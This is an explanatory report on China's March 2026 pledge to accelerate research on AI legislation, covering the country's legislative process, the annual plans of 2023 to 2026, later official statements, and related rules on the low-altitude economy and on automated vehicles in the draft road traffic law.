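# China's March 2026 pledge to speed up research on artificial intelligence legislation

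## What the justice minister said, and who makes law in China

On 12 March 2026 China's Minister of Justice, He Rong, told reporters in Beijing that the government would speed up research on legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) and for the low-altitude economy, the official name for business built on drones, air taxis and other low-flying aircraft. She was describing the government's legislative plans for the year, on the last day of the annual session of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. China already has many rules on AI, most of them written by ministries and agencies for a particular technology or use. In early December 2026 there was still no single statute covering the whole subject. In the newest national plan for digital development, officials pledged only to "advance" basic legislation on AI, as Cailian Press reported in *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026).

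### The statement of 12 March

He Rong was speaking at the Ministers' Corridor, where ministers take questions from the press during NPC sessions. The session had opened on 5 March, and CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, places her interview after the closing meeting. *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says she was responding to "a media query" but does not give the question. She answered with a numbered list of priorities for the whole year, which suggests that the reporter had asked about legislation in general and that she chose AI as an example herself.

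The fullest account of that list in English is CCTV+'s *China to strengthen legislation in key sectors, emerging fields, foreign-related domains* (2026), from the video service of the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV). It has one clip of the minister for each of four areas:

1. Business environment. The government would write regulations for a unified national market, to deal with local protectionism, improper barriers to market entry and what CCTV translates as "rat-race competition".
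2. Science and technology. Here she placed AI and the low-altitude economy, together with a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and new regulations on airspace.
3. People's livelihoods. She promised administrative regulations on water supply, pharmaceuticals, road transport and the safety of housing.
4. Opening-up. The government would work on laws and regulations to make trade, investment and customs clearance easier.

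She introduced the second area by saying that AI had become a "buzzword" at that year's "two sessions", the NPC meeting and the parallel meeting of the country's top political advisory body. She then pledged, in CCTV's translation, that "we will accelerate research on legislation in fields such as artificial intelligence", and named the low-altitude economy as the second such field.

The minister promised to revise an existing law on road traffic and to write regulations on airspace, water supply and the unified market. AI and the low-altitude economy are the only subjects in the four clips for which she promised research without promising a legal text. She gave no date for a bill and did not say whether the outcome would be one law, several laws or something of lower rank.

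The regulatory news service MLex headed its summary *China to accelerate AI legislation, revise road-traffic safety law this year* (2026), which drops the word "research" and leaves readers expecting a bill. Xinhua kept the word in its headline but moved AI from the second area to the top of the story. CGTN reported only the part about the business environment and did not mention AI. The pledge took up half a sentence in He Rong's answer, and editors gave it much of its prominence on 13 March.

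### Whether she mentioned risk

Accounts of the pledge usually pair two aims, encouraging innovation and guarding against risks. The CCTV clip includes only the first. It begins with promoting innovation in science and technology and ends after the four legislative projects. The second aim comes from Xinhua, which reports that the minister stressed the need to "guard against potential risks and ensure both development and security". The wording is Xinhua's paraphrase, not a direct quotation from her.

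CCTV probably cut the sentence. The video lasts two minutes and 33 seconds, including library footage of humanoid robots and a port, and the clips of He Rong are separate excerpts with other shots between them. MLex also reports a promise to protect workers in new forms of employment, which appears in none of the four clips. She therefore said more than CCTV kept, and the omitted parts could easily have included a line about risk. A Xinhua writer may instead have added the balance, since development and security are a stock pair in Chinese official language.

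The pairing is therefore good evidence of what she meant, but not of her exact wording. For instance, anyone who argued that innovation comes first for the government because it comes first in the sentence would be relying on a Xinhua editor's word order. Even the CCTV quotation is a slightly loose translation, since the same page gives the opening of the pledge as both "This year" and "In 2026".

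### What the Ministry of Justice does

In July 2026 He Rong listed government legislation, the enforcement of criminal punishments, public legal services and legal work involving foreign countries among the duties of China's Ministry of Justice, according to the Xinhua reporter Qi Qi (2026) in *法治中国建设成果丰硕 为经济社会高质量发展保驾护航*. The duty that matters for AI is government legislation, which covers the bills and regulations that come out of the State Council, China's cabinet.

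Xinhua lists three tasks under that heading, taken from the ministry's website. The ministry plans the government's overall legislative work. It drafts laws and administrative regulations, or organises other bodies to draft them. It also coordinates, which in practice means getting ministries with overlapping powers to agree on a text. Coordination would be a large task for AI legislation, because the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police, among others, all have a stake.

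A recent revision of the Civil Aviation Law shows the limits of the justice ministry's role. The law dated from 1996, and one reason for revising it was the low-altitude economy. The Ministry of Justice studied the problem with the Ministry of Transport and the civil aviation regulator, and they put a draft out for public comment. The transport minister, Liu Wei (2025), presented the bill to the legislature in February 2025 in a speech, *关于《中华人民共和国民用航空法（修订草案）》的说明*, and said he was acting on behalf of the State Council. The justice ministry had helped to prepare the text but had no vote on it. He Rong can likewise have an AI law studied and drafted, and press other ministries to settle their differences over it, but she cannot pass it.

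By mid-September 2026 the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects since the start of the year, a deputy minister told the press conference covered by Qi Qi (2026) in *扎实推进全面依法治国和司法行政事业高质量发展*. Some were bills, including one on finance, which then went to the legislature. Others were regulations that the State Council could issue itself. Xinhua's *China formulates, revises 150 sets of administrative regulations* (2025) reports He Rong's figures for 2021–25, when 53 proposals were sent to the legislature and 150 administrative regulations were made or revised. Roughly three quarters of what the central government produced in those years therefore did not need a vote of the legislature. The State Council could also regulate AI this way, at least on matters that do not require a statute.

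### The bodies that decide

The NPC meets in full for about a week each March and passes few laws at that session. On the day He Rong spoke, the deputies passed three, none of them about AI: an environmental code, a law on ethnic unity and a law on national development planning. *三部新法镌刻中国立法新坐标* (2026), a commentary in the local newspaper Zhoushan Evening News, treated three in a single session as a remarkable number.

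The NPC Standing Committee passes most national laws. It is much smaller than the full congress and meets through the year. Its chairman, Zhao Leji, reports to the congress on its work, and he presented the *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) three days before He Rong's interview. If China enacts an AI law, the Standing Committee is the body most likely to pass it, and the State Council is the most likely to submit the bill.

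Each of these two institutions publishes an annual legislative plan listing the bills and projects it means to work on, and both plans for 2026 mention AI. The Communist Party oversees both plans. The State Council's plan goes to the Party's Central Committee for approval before publication, as the circular from the State Council General Office (2025) records for the 2025 edition. In its 2026 plan, the NPC Standing Committee (2026) sets out the Party's leadership of lawmaking before listing any bill, and specifies the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party's central authorities. The committee's inner group of chairpersons adopted that plan in principle in December 2025 and amended it on 20 April 2026, some five weeks after He Rong's statement.

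The same order of precedence applies in the ministry. He Rong is both minister and secretary of the ministry's Party leadership group, and *推动依法治国和依规治党有机统一* (2026), Legal Daily's 25 November interview with her, gives the Party post first. In the interview, she describes governing the country by law and governing the Party by its own rules as a single whole, rooted in the Party's overall leadership.

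China's justice minister does not propose a national AI law on her own initiative. When she raises a subject on camera at the Ministers' Corridor, more senior people have probably already agreed that it is a priority. Her March pledge is therefore a fairly reliable sign of the direction of policy, but a much weaker guide to timing, which the Party leadership and the Standing Committee decide.

### The ranks of legal rule

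"Legislation" in the pledge can refer to rules with quite different legal force. The main kinds of national and local rules below the constitution are as follows.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | An example related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee | The clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | The regulation protecting the layout designs of integrated circuits |
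| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency | The rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content |
| Local regulation | A provincial or city people's congress or its standing committee | Shenzhen's regulation on promoting the AI industry |

The examples at the first and third levels come from Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whom Legal Daily interviewed for *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi also counts the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and similar generated media) as departmental rules. Qi lists the regulation on chip layouts among those newly in force in 2026. It relates to AI only because it protects chip designs, including those of AI chips.

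The local example is the most explicit about AI but has the narrowest reach, since it applies only in Shenzhen. The city legislature passed the *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) on 30 August 2022, and it took effect that November. Most of its chapters cover support for the industry, including basic research, infrastructure and new uses for the technology, and one covers governance. Shenzhen is a special economic zone, and such zones may pass regulations that depart from the details of national rules as long as they keep to the basic principles. Article 1 accordingly bases the regulation on the "basic principles" of national laws and administrative regulations.

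A law prevails over everything below it in the table, and an administrative regulation prevails over the two kinds below it. Neither a departmental rule nor a local regulation automatically prevails over the other. If they conflict, the State Council gives an opinion, and in some cases the Standing Committee has to decide.

A rule's rank also limits what it may contain. A Chinese ministry acting alone cannot create a new kind of licence and can set only modest fines. Anything beyond that requires a law or an administrative regulation. The central government enforces these limits. In about the first eight months of 2026, the Ministry of Justice examined 1,463 regulations and rules and took action over 74, Qi reports. The faults included business licensing requirements that the issuing body had no power to impose and penalties lighter than those prescribed by higher law.

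This matters in practice for AI because many of the existing duties are set at the departmental level. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi argues that the requirements for companies to file their algorithms with the regulator and undergo security assessments should eventually move to a higher rank, where they would carry more authority and be easier to enforce. Either a law or an administrative regulation could do that, and He Rong's pledge is compatible with either. In the same answer, she used "legislation" for both the revision of a statute and regulations that the State Council issues on its own, and she did not say which she meant for AI.

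## What "research on legislation" means, and what became of the pledge

The word "research" limits He Rong's pledge most. Chinese officials use it for the work that comes before a bill exists. They study whether the country needs a law on a subject, what the law should cover and which body should write it, usually by consulting ministries, companies, courts and scholars and by comparing foreign statutes. That work can end in a bill, an administrative regulation or a decision to wait. By promising to speed it up, the minister committed the government to reaching a conclusion sooner, without committing it to a particular outcome.

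Research can also include drafting. In its 2026 plan, the NPC Standing Committee asks for "research and drafting" on AI, and writing trial clauses is one way to find out whether ministries can agree. A working draft may therefore already exist inside the government. But by early December 2026, no official body had published a draft or announced sending one to the legislature, the first steps that outsiders can check.

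### The steps from research to a law

The Legislation Law, the statute on how China makes laws, is quite precise about the later steps and says little about how long the earlier ones may take. In order, they are:

1. Research. Ministries, the legislature's own committees and scholars all take part, and there is no time limit. The State Council has governed telecommunications by administrative regulation since 2000, for instance, and in 2026 a telecommunications law was still only a preparatory project, the official term for an item with no fixed date for a first reading.
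2. Listing on a plan. Each NPC Standing Committee since 1993 has adopted a plan for its five-year term, which needs the approval of the Party's central leadership, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature. The committee has also adopted annual plans since 2008, and the State Council publishes its own each year.
3. Drafting. One ministry usually writes the text, but several may share the work: the central bank and three other financial regulators drafted the finance bill of 2026. The drafters often publish a version for comment before the Ministry of Justice reviews the text. This commonly takes a year or more.
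4. Submission. The State Council approves the draft and sends it to the Standing Committee, where a minister introduces it, usually within weeks or a few months. He Rong did this herself in August 2026 for the road traffic bill. Other state bodies can submit bills too.
5. Readings. A bill normally goes through three readings at three separate sessions, and the Standing Committee usually meets every two months. Two readings are enough if members broadly agree, and one can be enough for a minor amendment. Between readings the committee publishes the draft, generally for at least 30 days, and its staff revise it.
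6. Adoption. More than half of all the committee's members must vote in favour. The president then signs an order promulgating the law, often on the same day.

The readings can go quickly when the leadership wants a law. In 2026, the National Supervisory Commission, the state anti-corruption agency, submitted a bill against cross-border corruption. The Standing Committee first reviewed the bill's 47 articles on 25 August, People's Daily reported, and adopted the law on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The bill passed in 73 days, over two consecutive sessions, without the usual third reading. Two days before the vote, the committee's chairpersons heard a report on proposed changes and sent the revised text back to the session. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) describes this routine step for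 that bill and several others.

A revision of the Water Law went through all three readings within the same year, but other bills stall. A financial stability law had its first reading in December 2022 and was still listed for continued review in 2026.

Bills also change between readings. When the bankruptcy bill returned for its second reading in August 2026, it had new rules on what property individuals may keep when they are liable for a failed company's debts. Local authorities and experts had asked for more detail on how to treat such people. An AI bill would probably change more, because far more companies and agencies would have an interest in it.

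An AI law would be a new law, and new laws are also fairly rare. In the year before March 2026, the Standing Committee considered 40 drafts of various kinds and adopted 24, according to Zhao's work report. Six of the 24 were new laws, and 14 were revisions of existing ones.

### The AI law in the plans of 2023 to 2025

The State Council had named an AI law in its plans well before He Rong spoke, but it later removed the mention. This history changes how her pledge should be interpreted.

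| Published | Plan | How it treats AI legislation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council, annual | A draft AI law, among the bills in preparation for submission |
| September 2023 | NPC Standing Committee, five-year | No AI law among the 130 numbered projects |
| May 2024 | State Council, annual | A draft AI law, again among the bills in preparation |
| May 2025 | State Council, annual | No draft law; a general line on legislation for AI's "healthy development" |
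| May 2025 | NPC Standing Committee, annual | AI legislation among the preparatory projects |
| May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee, annual | Legislation on AI's "healthy development", among the preparatory projects |
| May 2026 | State Council, annual | A promise in the preface to speed up "comprehensive legislation"; no AI bill in the lists |

The first entry attracted attention because it came so soon after ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of digital regulation, singles out the draft AI law as notable. However, the State Council had only undertaken to prepare the draft. In the same plan it made a firmer commitment to submit a revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, and the Standing Committee passed that revision 17 months later, in November 2024.

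Some readers saw the difference at the time. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, says the State Council had "quietly announced that it would work toward drafting" a law, which is a fair account of what the entry meant.

The Standing Committee's five-year plan, which runs to 2028, has three categories, ranked by priority or by how ready a subject is for legislation. NPC Observer counts 79 projects in the first category, 51 in the second and about a dozen topics in the third, which is for possible legislation that needs more study. The 130 projects in the first two categories made it the second-largest such plan in the NPC's history, but they did not include an AI law. So from the autumn of 2023, the government was preparing a law that was not among the legislature's planned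 projects.

The State Council listed the draft law again in 2024 and dropped it in May 2025, which was probably a decision to shelve a single named statute. In March 2025, the Standing Committee had told the full congress that it would intensify research on legislation in AI, the digital economy and big data, China Daily reported. The legislature was still describing AI as a subject to study, even though the State Council had listed a draft law for two years running. By removing the draft from its plan, the State Council moved towards the legislature's position.

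The Standing Committee did keep AI on its own plan for 2025. *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, by the AI auditing company BABL AI, identifies AI legislation as a preliminary review project (another translation of "preparatory project") and infers "early-stage legislative momentum". The headline is overstated, because individual deputies had proposed the law, as they may at every annual session, and the NPC as a body had not. Deputies put forward 269 proposals in March 2025. A year later, according to Zhao, the Standing Committee had passed or taken up 27 of the legislative items they covered and had placed 50 on its plans.

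Little followed in public. The NPC's specialised committees report at the end of each year on what became of the deputies' proposals. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, by Changhao Wei, lists the AI law among the recurring proposals on which the 2025 reports gave "no meaningful updates". He Rong made her pledge a few weeks later, so the research she promised to speed up had been under way for at least a year without a public result.

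### March 2026: the pledge and the work report

Her sentence also closely followed one in the work report Zhao had delivered three days earlier, on 9 March. He named 13 laws the Standing Committee would write in 2026 and 19 it would revise, but for AI he used a different verb: "we will strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". The contrast is deliberate, and readers can tell from the verb alone whether to expect a bill.

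The pledge had hardly changed since March 2025. The one visible difference is that AI was now the only field named, whereas the earlier sentence had also listed the digital economy and big data. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that legislating for AI was a problem for the whole world and that China had to balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it. His remark is consistent with the committee still deciding what it wanted.

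He Rong added the word "accelerate". Her ministry coordinates government bills, so the word suggested that the State Council was taking up the subject again after dropping the draft law in 2025. The plans published two months later partly support that reading.

### The two plans of 11 May 2026

The NPC Standing Committee and the State Council published their annual plans on the same Monday, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. The Standing Committee listed no AI bill among the 15 up for continued review, three of which the full congress had already passed in March, or the 19 due for a first reading.

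AI appears in the next part of the plan, among the preparatory projects. The committee lists 22 laws there, from a pharmacists law to a revision of the Tourism Law, and then four subjects with no law named for them: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, cyberbullying, and the "healthy development" of AI. It asks "the parties concerned", whom it does not identify, to move quickly on research and drafting, and says it will arrange review as circumstances allow.

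How much is such a listing worth? Other bills from 2026 suggest that a low category need not hold a project back for long:

- Cyberbullying is in the same sentence of the plan as AI. On 29 July, 11 weeks after publication, the Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft law on it, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).
- An amendment of the Lawyers Law was one of the 22 named preparatory projects. It was before the Standing Committee by August.
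- A revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law is not named in the committee's plan at all, yet a second draft came up at the same August session, as People's Daily reported from a briefing by the committee's spokesman.

The defence bill probably got there through a general clause in the Standing Committee's plan. The clause leaves room for any bill that the Party leadership's decisions require, and it mentions national defence, national security and "new quality productive forces", the Party's phrase for growth based on advanced technology. An AI bill would easily fit the last of these, so the leadership could bring one forward at short notice without waiting for a new plan.

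Unlike AI legislation, the lawyers bill and the defence bill are also on the State Council's list of 14 bills to submit in 2026, which names the body responsible for drafting each one. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) has a full translation. The State Council is preparing another 28 bills, including ones on cybercrime, aerospace and telecommunications, without committing to submit them in 2026. AI is not among those either, nor among the 24 administrative regulations that the State Council planned to make or revise.

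AI legislation appears instead in the preface, where the State Council promises that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". In the same passage, it promises better legislation on what all AI depends on, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of the technology. "Comprehensive legislation" could mean one broad AI law with narrower rules around it, or a set of measures that together cover the field.

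The 2026 plan has the most ambitious wording of the four, because the State Council had not previously promised to speed up legislation on AI as a whole. But the pledge is in the preface, a weaker position than in the 2023 and 2024 plans, which included a draft AI law in the list of bills in preparation. Position seems a better guide than wording to what will happen soon, because an entry in the list of 14 gives a particular ministry a task for the year and a sentence in the preface does not.

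A bill can be missing from the State Council's list because it has already moved on to the legislature, as the revised Trademark Law had in 2026. China IP Law Update at first treated that bill's absence as noteworthy, but Wei then pointed out that it was on the Standing Committee's plan. This cannot explain the absence of AI legislation, because the Standing Committee has no AI bill in either of its lists for review.

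### What officials said from May to July

Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng returned to the subject at a press conference on 27 May. According to CCTV's account, Wu's plan for the year covered the same four areas as He Rong's answer in March, in the same order, and only the item on AI had expanded. He Rong had spoken of research on legislation in fields such as AI, while Wu promised to speed up "research on and advance" comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development. Wu used the State Council's new description of the legislation but restored He Rong's word "research", which the State Council had left out of its preface.

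That makes Wu's statement slightly more cautious than the plan published 16 days earlier, although many readers will have taken it as a step forward. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported that the ministry would "speed up legislation", leaving out the word "research". MLex also noted that the Supreme People's Court had put rules for AI cases on its agenda. Courts can adopt such rules without waiting for a statute.

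More reports that China was accelerating AI legislation appeared in early July. One was China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), published on 5 July, which opens by saying that China "intends to accelerate legislation to improve artificial intelligence governance". The article is an English version of the Legal Daily interview with the scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, and was not based on any new document. The Legal Daily reporter begins by quoting the two plans of 11 May, and Zhi pointed to the same plans when asked about the latest progress.

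Speaking as a scholar, Zhi describes in the interview a sequence in which China first makes rules for particular fields and then passes a unified AI law once conditions are ripe. He gives no year for the unified law. He also lists what he thinks legal work on AI should concentrate on over the next three to five years, including the circulation of data and liability for harm. The interview offers little support for reading the July reports as a sign that a bill was close.

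After a press conference on 31 July by Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, news headlines reported that the agency would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law". In Chinese, the name appeared in the marks used for titles of books and laws, which suggested that a specific statute was on its way. That would have been a real change, since the State Council had not listed a law by that name since 2024.

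The evidence for it is thin. The technology site IThome used the headline, but its article does not quote Jiang on legislation. It reports his remarks on monitoring risks, on AI's effect on jobs, and on letting AI, which he compared to a fast horse, run both quickly and steadily. Sina Finance's *让AI跑得既快又稳！国家发展改革委：加快人工智能法立法进程* (2026), an item from the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, makes the same claim in its headline and a hashtag. Since two outlets ran it, Jiang probably said something about AI legislation. It is less certain that he used the formal name of a law, since an editor could easily have shortened a longer official phrase to "AI Law".

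### November 2026: new phrases, no draft

Two further statements came in early November. On 2 November Beijing News reported a speech by Yang Xiangbin, who heads the Ministry of Justice's bureau for public legal services. Yang said that China should advance legislation related to AI, as well as a separate law on judicial assistance in international civil and commercial cases. Yang was speaking at a conference on international commercial rules, held for the centenary of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law. Yang's bureau deals with matters such as lawyers and arbitration, and the remark was a recommendation. It shows little more than that people in the ministry still spoke of AI legislation as work to be done.

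The statement on 3 November was more significant. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would review China's experience of governing AI and speed up "basic and comprehensive" legislation. Wang described the aim as building the main structure of an AI legal system, using the stock phrase "four beams and eight pillars". Work on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications would continue at the same time.

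Wang added "basic" to the State Council's May wording. In Chinese legal writing, a basic law for a field sets out principles and divides up responsibilities, and more detailed rules then build on it. The addition therefore points a little more strongly towards a framework statute than "comprehensive" did alone. But Wang spoke of legislation without calling it a law, and described a system with several parts. Wang is also a planning official, so the wording does not represent a decision by the legislature.

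Caixin, a Chinese business news organisation, reported Wang's remarks on 4 November as a new development. It also mentioned He Rong's pledge in March and noted that China still had no dedicated national law on AI. The two statements, made eight months apart, differed mainly in how they described the legislation. Neither official named a drafting body or gave a date for a bill.

The Standing Committee was in session that same week, and on 6 November it ratified the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. It adopted four laws that day, on corruption, public-interest litigation by prosecutors, Antarctica and water. All four had been on the committee's lists of bills for review in May, and Zhao had named them in his March report as laws to write or revise.

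The new national plan for digital development uses "advance", a milder verb than the "accelerate" that He Rong, the State Council, Wu and Wang had all used. A single verb in a five-year plan is limited evidence, but the official language has not become steadily firmer since March.

No official source gives 2027, or any other year, as the target for an AI law. The NPC Standing Committee's next plan could change that by moving AI from the preparatory projects to the bills for first reading. Outsiders may have to wait to see that plan, since the public did not see the 2026 one until more than four months after its adoption in principle.

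## The narrower laws announced in the same statement

Besides AI, He Rong promised to accelerate research on the low-altitude economy, revise the Road Traffic Safety Law and formulate regulations on airspace management. By December these items had fared quite differently, so they offer a rough test of how well a minister's choice of verb predicts what happens afterwards.

### What each verb predicted

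"Revise" implies that there is already a statute to amend, while "research" does not imply that any text exists. "Formulate" is harder to interpret because Chinese officials use it for everything from a first draft to final publication. English reports interpreted it differently. Xinhua wrote that the government would "introduce" the airspace regulations in 2026, while MLex wrote only of drafting them.

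| Subject | Verb in March | State Council plan, May | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Accelerate research | Preface only | No official draft published |
| Low-altitude economy | Accelerate research | No bill listed | No dedicated law |
| Road Traffic Safety Law | Revise | Bill to submit in 2026 | First reading in August, not yet adopted |
| Airspace management | Formulate | Regulation in preparation | Apparently not issued |

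Zhao Leji's work report had made the same distinction, calling for research on AI legislation but revisions to the road traffic law, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026* (2026) reported.

"Revise" and "research" were reliable guides, although it is easy to predict that research will produce no law within nine months. "Formulate" was less reliable. In March, He Rong promised to formulate regulations on six subjects, but the State Council's plan, as translated by China IP Law Update, puts them at two different stages. The regulations on the unified national market, water supply and pharmaceuticals are among the 24 to make or revise, while those on airspace and road transport, and what appears to be the one on housing safety, are only in preparation. Anyone relying on the verb would have expected all six to be at the same stage, so here too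 an item's place in the plan was the better guide.

### The low-altitude economy and its rules

The low-altitude economy is business that uses aircraft flying below 1,000 metres. Xinhua's *China moves to boost low-altitude economy through legislation* (2025) gives drone delivery and aerial sightseeing as examples and cites a projected market of 1.5 trillion yuan, about 210 billion US dollars, for 2025. The aircraft range from small camera drones to helicopters and electric air taxis that take off vertically. Some air taxis have no pilot on board.

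Most of these aircraft are civilian, but the military controls much of the sky they need. Under China's basic flight rules, the air force organises flight control across the country, and civil aviation authorities direct civil traffic within the areas assigned to them. A central commission above them sets airspace policy. A delivery company that wants a new route may therefore depend on decisions by both the armed forces and its own regulator.

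The State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly issued the main rules for drones, the Interim Regulations on the Management of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, which took effect in January 2024. They divide drones into five classes, from micro drones of under 250 grams to large ones of more than 150 kilograms, and require owners to register them under their real names. Drones of up to 25 kilograms can generally fly below 120 metres without prior approval, outside restricted areas such as those around airports. For most other flights, the operator must apply by noon the day before. Medium and large civilian drones also need airworthiness approval, as crewed aircraft do. In its report on Vice Minister Wu Zeng's May 2026 review of the government's lawmaking, CCTV listed these regulations among the achievements of the previous five years.

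The revised Civil Aviation Law ranks above them. The Standing Committee adopted it in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua, the version at second reading was the first to include provisions on the low-altitude economy. It required the state to allocate low-altitude airspace better, develop platforms for serving and supervising civil flights, and develop systems for certifying aircraft and managing their flights. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted in the same report, expected these measures to shorten flight approvals, which he described as a common difficulty for the industry. That may be optimistic, because the provisions require the government to improve the system but do not specify which airspace is open or how long an approval may take.

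The missing airspace regulations would have to settle much of that. The office of the national air traffic commission published a draft for comment in November 2023, so the work was well advanced when He Rong mentioned it. Two and a half years later, the State Council still listed them among 20 new regulations in preparation, without naming a drafting body or committing to finish in 2026. No public source confirms the reason, but the most likely obstacle is the division of airspace between civilian and military users, because a rule that opens airspace to one takes some control from the other.

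A dedicated low-altitude law is further away. In March 2025, a group of NPC deputies proposed one to promote the industry, and the legislature's financial and economic committee asked the regulators for their views. According to Wei, the regulators agreed "in principle" but pointed out that the industry was still moving from trial uses to regulated development, and that no other country had mature experience to borrow. They preferred to meet urgent needs with lower-ranking rules. The committee accepted this and recommended that the regulators "strengthen research and put forward legislative proposals at the appropriate time", a phrase Wei calls formulaic.

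He Rong promised to speed up research on low-altitude legislation soon after that exchange became public. In this case at least, "research" was close to a polite way of saying "not yet". It may have meant the same for AI in March, but both annual plans then included AI, while the State Council listed no low-altitude bill. Wu still mentioned the two subjects together in May.

Lower-ranking rules have continued to appear in the meantime, as the regulators intended. The Ministry of Transport's 2026 legislative plan includes revised rules for businesses in general aviation (civil flying other than airline services) and new rules for licensing them. The ministry also planned to finish work on a revised airport regulation. Shenzhen has had a local regulation to promote the low-altitude economy since February 2024, and it also has one for AI.

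### The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law

The traffic law took effect in 2004, and the legislature had since amended only individual articles, in 2007, 2011 and 2021. The bill that He Rong presented on 25 August 2026 rewrites the whole statute in 170 articles. Most of it is about ordinary traffic. For example, it raises the speed limit for electric bicycles in cycle lanes from 15 to 20 kilometres an hour and bans groups from exercising in the road without permission. Another article, described by Legal Daily, bans internet platforms from using algorithms to force or tacitly encourage workers to break traffic rules, a common complaint about food delivery apps.

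The nine articles on automated vehicles form their own chapter, which MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as China's first dedicated statutory framework for such vehicles. An unofficial English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, includes the full chapter.

Its rules depend on the distinction between automated driving and driver assistance. An automated vehicle does all of the driving, continuously and in place of a driver, within its "design operating conditions", meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which the maker built the system. A driver-assistance function does only part of the driving. If a car has only driver assistance, or if the automated system is off, the ordinary rules apply and the person at the wheel is the driver. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at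 Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper China Youth Daily that with assistance the user is still driving, whereas with automation the system is. He therefore thinks the present law's rules for conventional vehicles cannot apply directly to automated ones.

To get an automated vehicle onto the road, its maker or importer would have to take these steps:

1. Have a qualified testing body check that the vehicle complies with traffic rules. A model that has not passed cannot get a production or import licence.
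2. Make sure that the system cannot be switched on outside its design operating conditions.
3. Train the owner and supply plain instructions, including what to do in an emergency.

The vehicle must also be registered with the traffic police before anyone may use its automated function on the road. The draft sets fines of up to ten times the illegal gains for altering that function without authorisation or for adding an automated system to a registered car. The police can also have the vehicle scrapped if it cannot be restored to its original state.

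If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while the automated function is on, the maker or importer is responsible for the violation. A company that believes its system didn't contribute to the violation must prove it. Under the Chinese text, the company has to submit to the authorities' handling of the violation. The English translation has the manufacturer "handle the matter", which wrongly suggests that the company investigates itself.

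The police may retrieve a vehicle's data after a crash, and the company must cooperate. The Ministry of Public Security would also work with other departments to organise risk assessments of automated systems. If a system poses a danger, regulators can order the company to suspend or end its use. Such an order is probably a more serious threat to a large carmaker than traffic fines.

The ban on exaggerated advertising is weaker than the news reports suggest. People's Daily summarises it as a prohibition on false or exaggerated claims about automated driving. Zheng hopes it will stop companies from overselling, and points to serious accidents in which drivers trusted an assistance system too much and failed to take over in time. But the draft's article applies to makers and importers of automated vehicles, and covers claims that do not match the operating conditions of the automated function.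 It is unclear whether this covers a company that sells only driver assistance and advertises it as something more, which is Zheng's main worry. The draft's penalties chapter also sets no specific fine for breaking the ban, so regulators would have to rely on general advertising and consumer law.

The legislature published the draft traffic bill on 28 August and took comments until 26 September. It normally reports on the comments, and the changes made in response, when a bill returns for its next reading. The traffic bill's next step was a second reading, which had apparently not happened by early December. The bill was not among the laws that the Standing Committee adopted in November.

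Even if adopted, the draft would leave the details of the compliance test and the handling of violations to the Ministry of Public Security and other departments, and the details of insurance to the State Council. "Functional" unmanned vehicles, a category that includes small delivery vehicles, would get separate rules.

### A driverless taxi hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi with its automated system on runs a red light and injures a cyclist who had the right of way. A taxi company owns the car, and a carmaker built it. The legal questions are whom the police should punish for the violation and who should compensate the cyclist.

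Under the present law, the police would normally punish the driver for the red light, but this car has no driver. The closest rule covers offences caught on camera and allows the police to penalise a vehicle's owner or manager, so the taxi company would probably be penalised. Shenzhen has already adopted this approach in a local regulation, under which the police deal with the owner or manager when a fully automated car breaks a traffic rule with no driver in it.

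The draft moves that responsibility to the carmaker, unless the carmaker can prove that the automated function was not involved. It does not specify the penalty. The standard fine for a motor vehicle that breaks traffic rules is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases, but the article setting that fine lists drivers, owners and managers as the people who pay it and does not mention manufacturers. The Ministry of Public Security would presumably set the penalty for carmakers in its detailed rules.

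The draft changes much less about compensation. Under both the present law and the draft, the car's compulsory insurer pays first. The limits set in 2020 are 18,000 yuan for medical costs and 180,000 yuan for death or disability, so a badly injured cyclist could easily need more. The "motor vehicle party" pays the rest, since the cyclist did nothing wrong. It would pay less if the cyclist had also been at fault.

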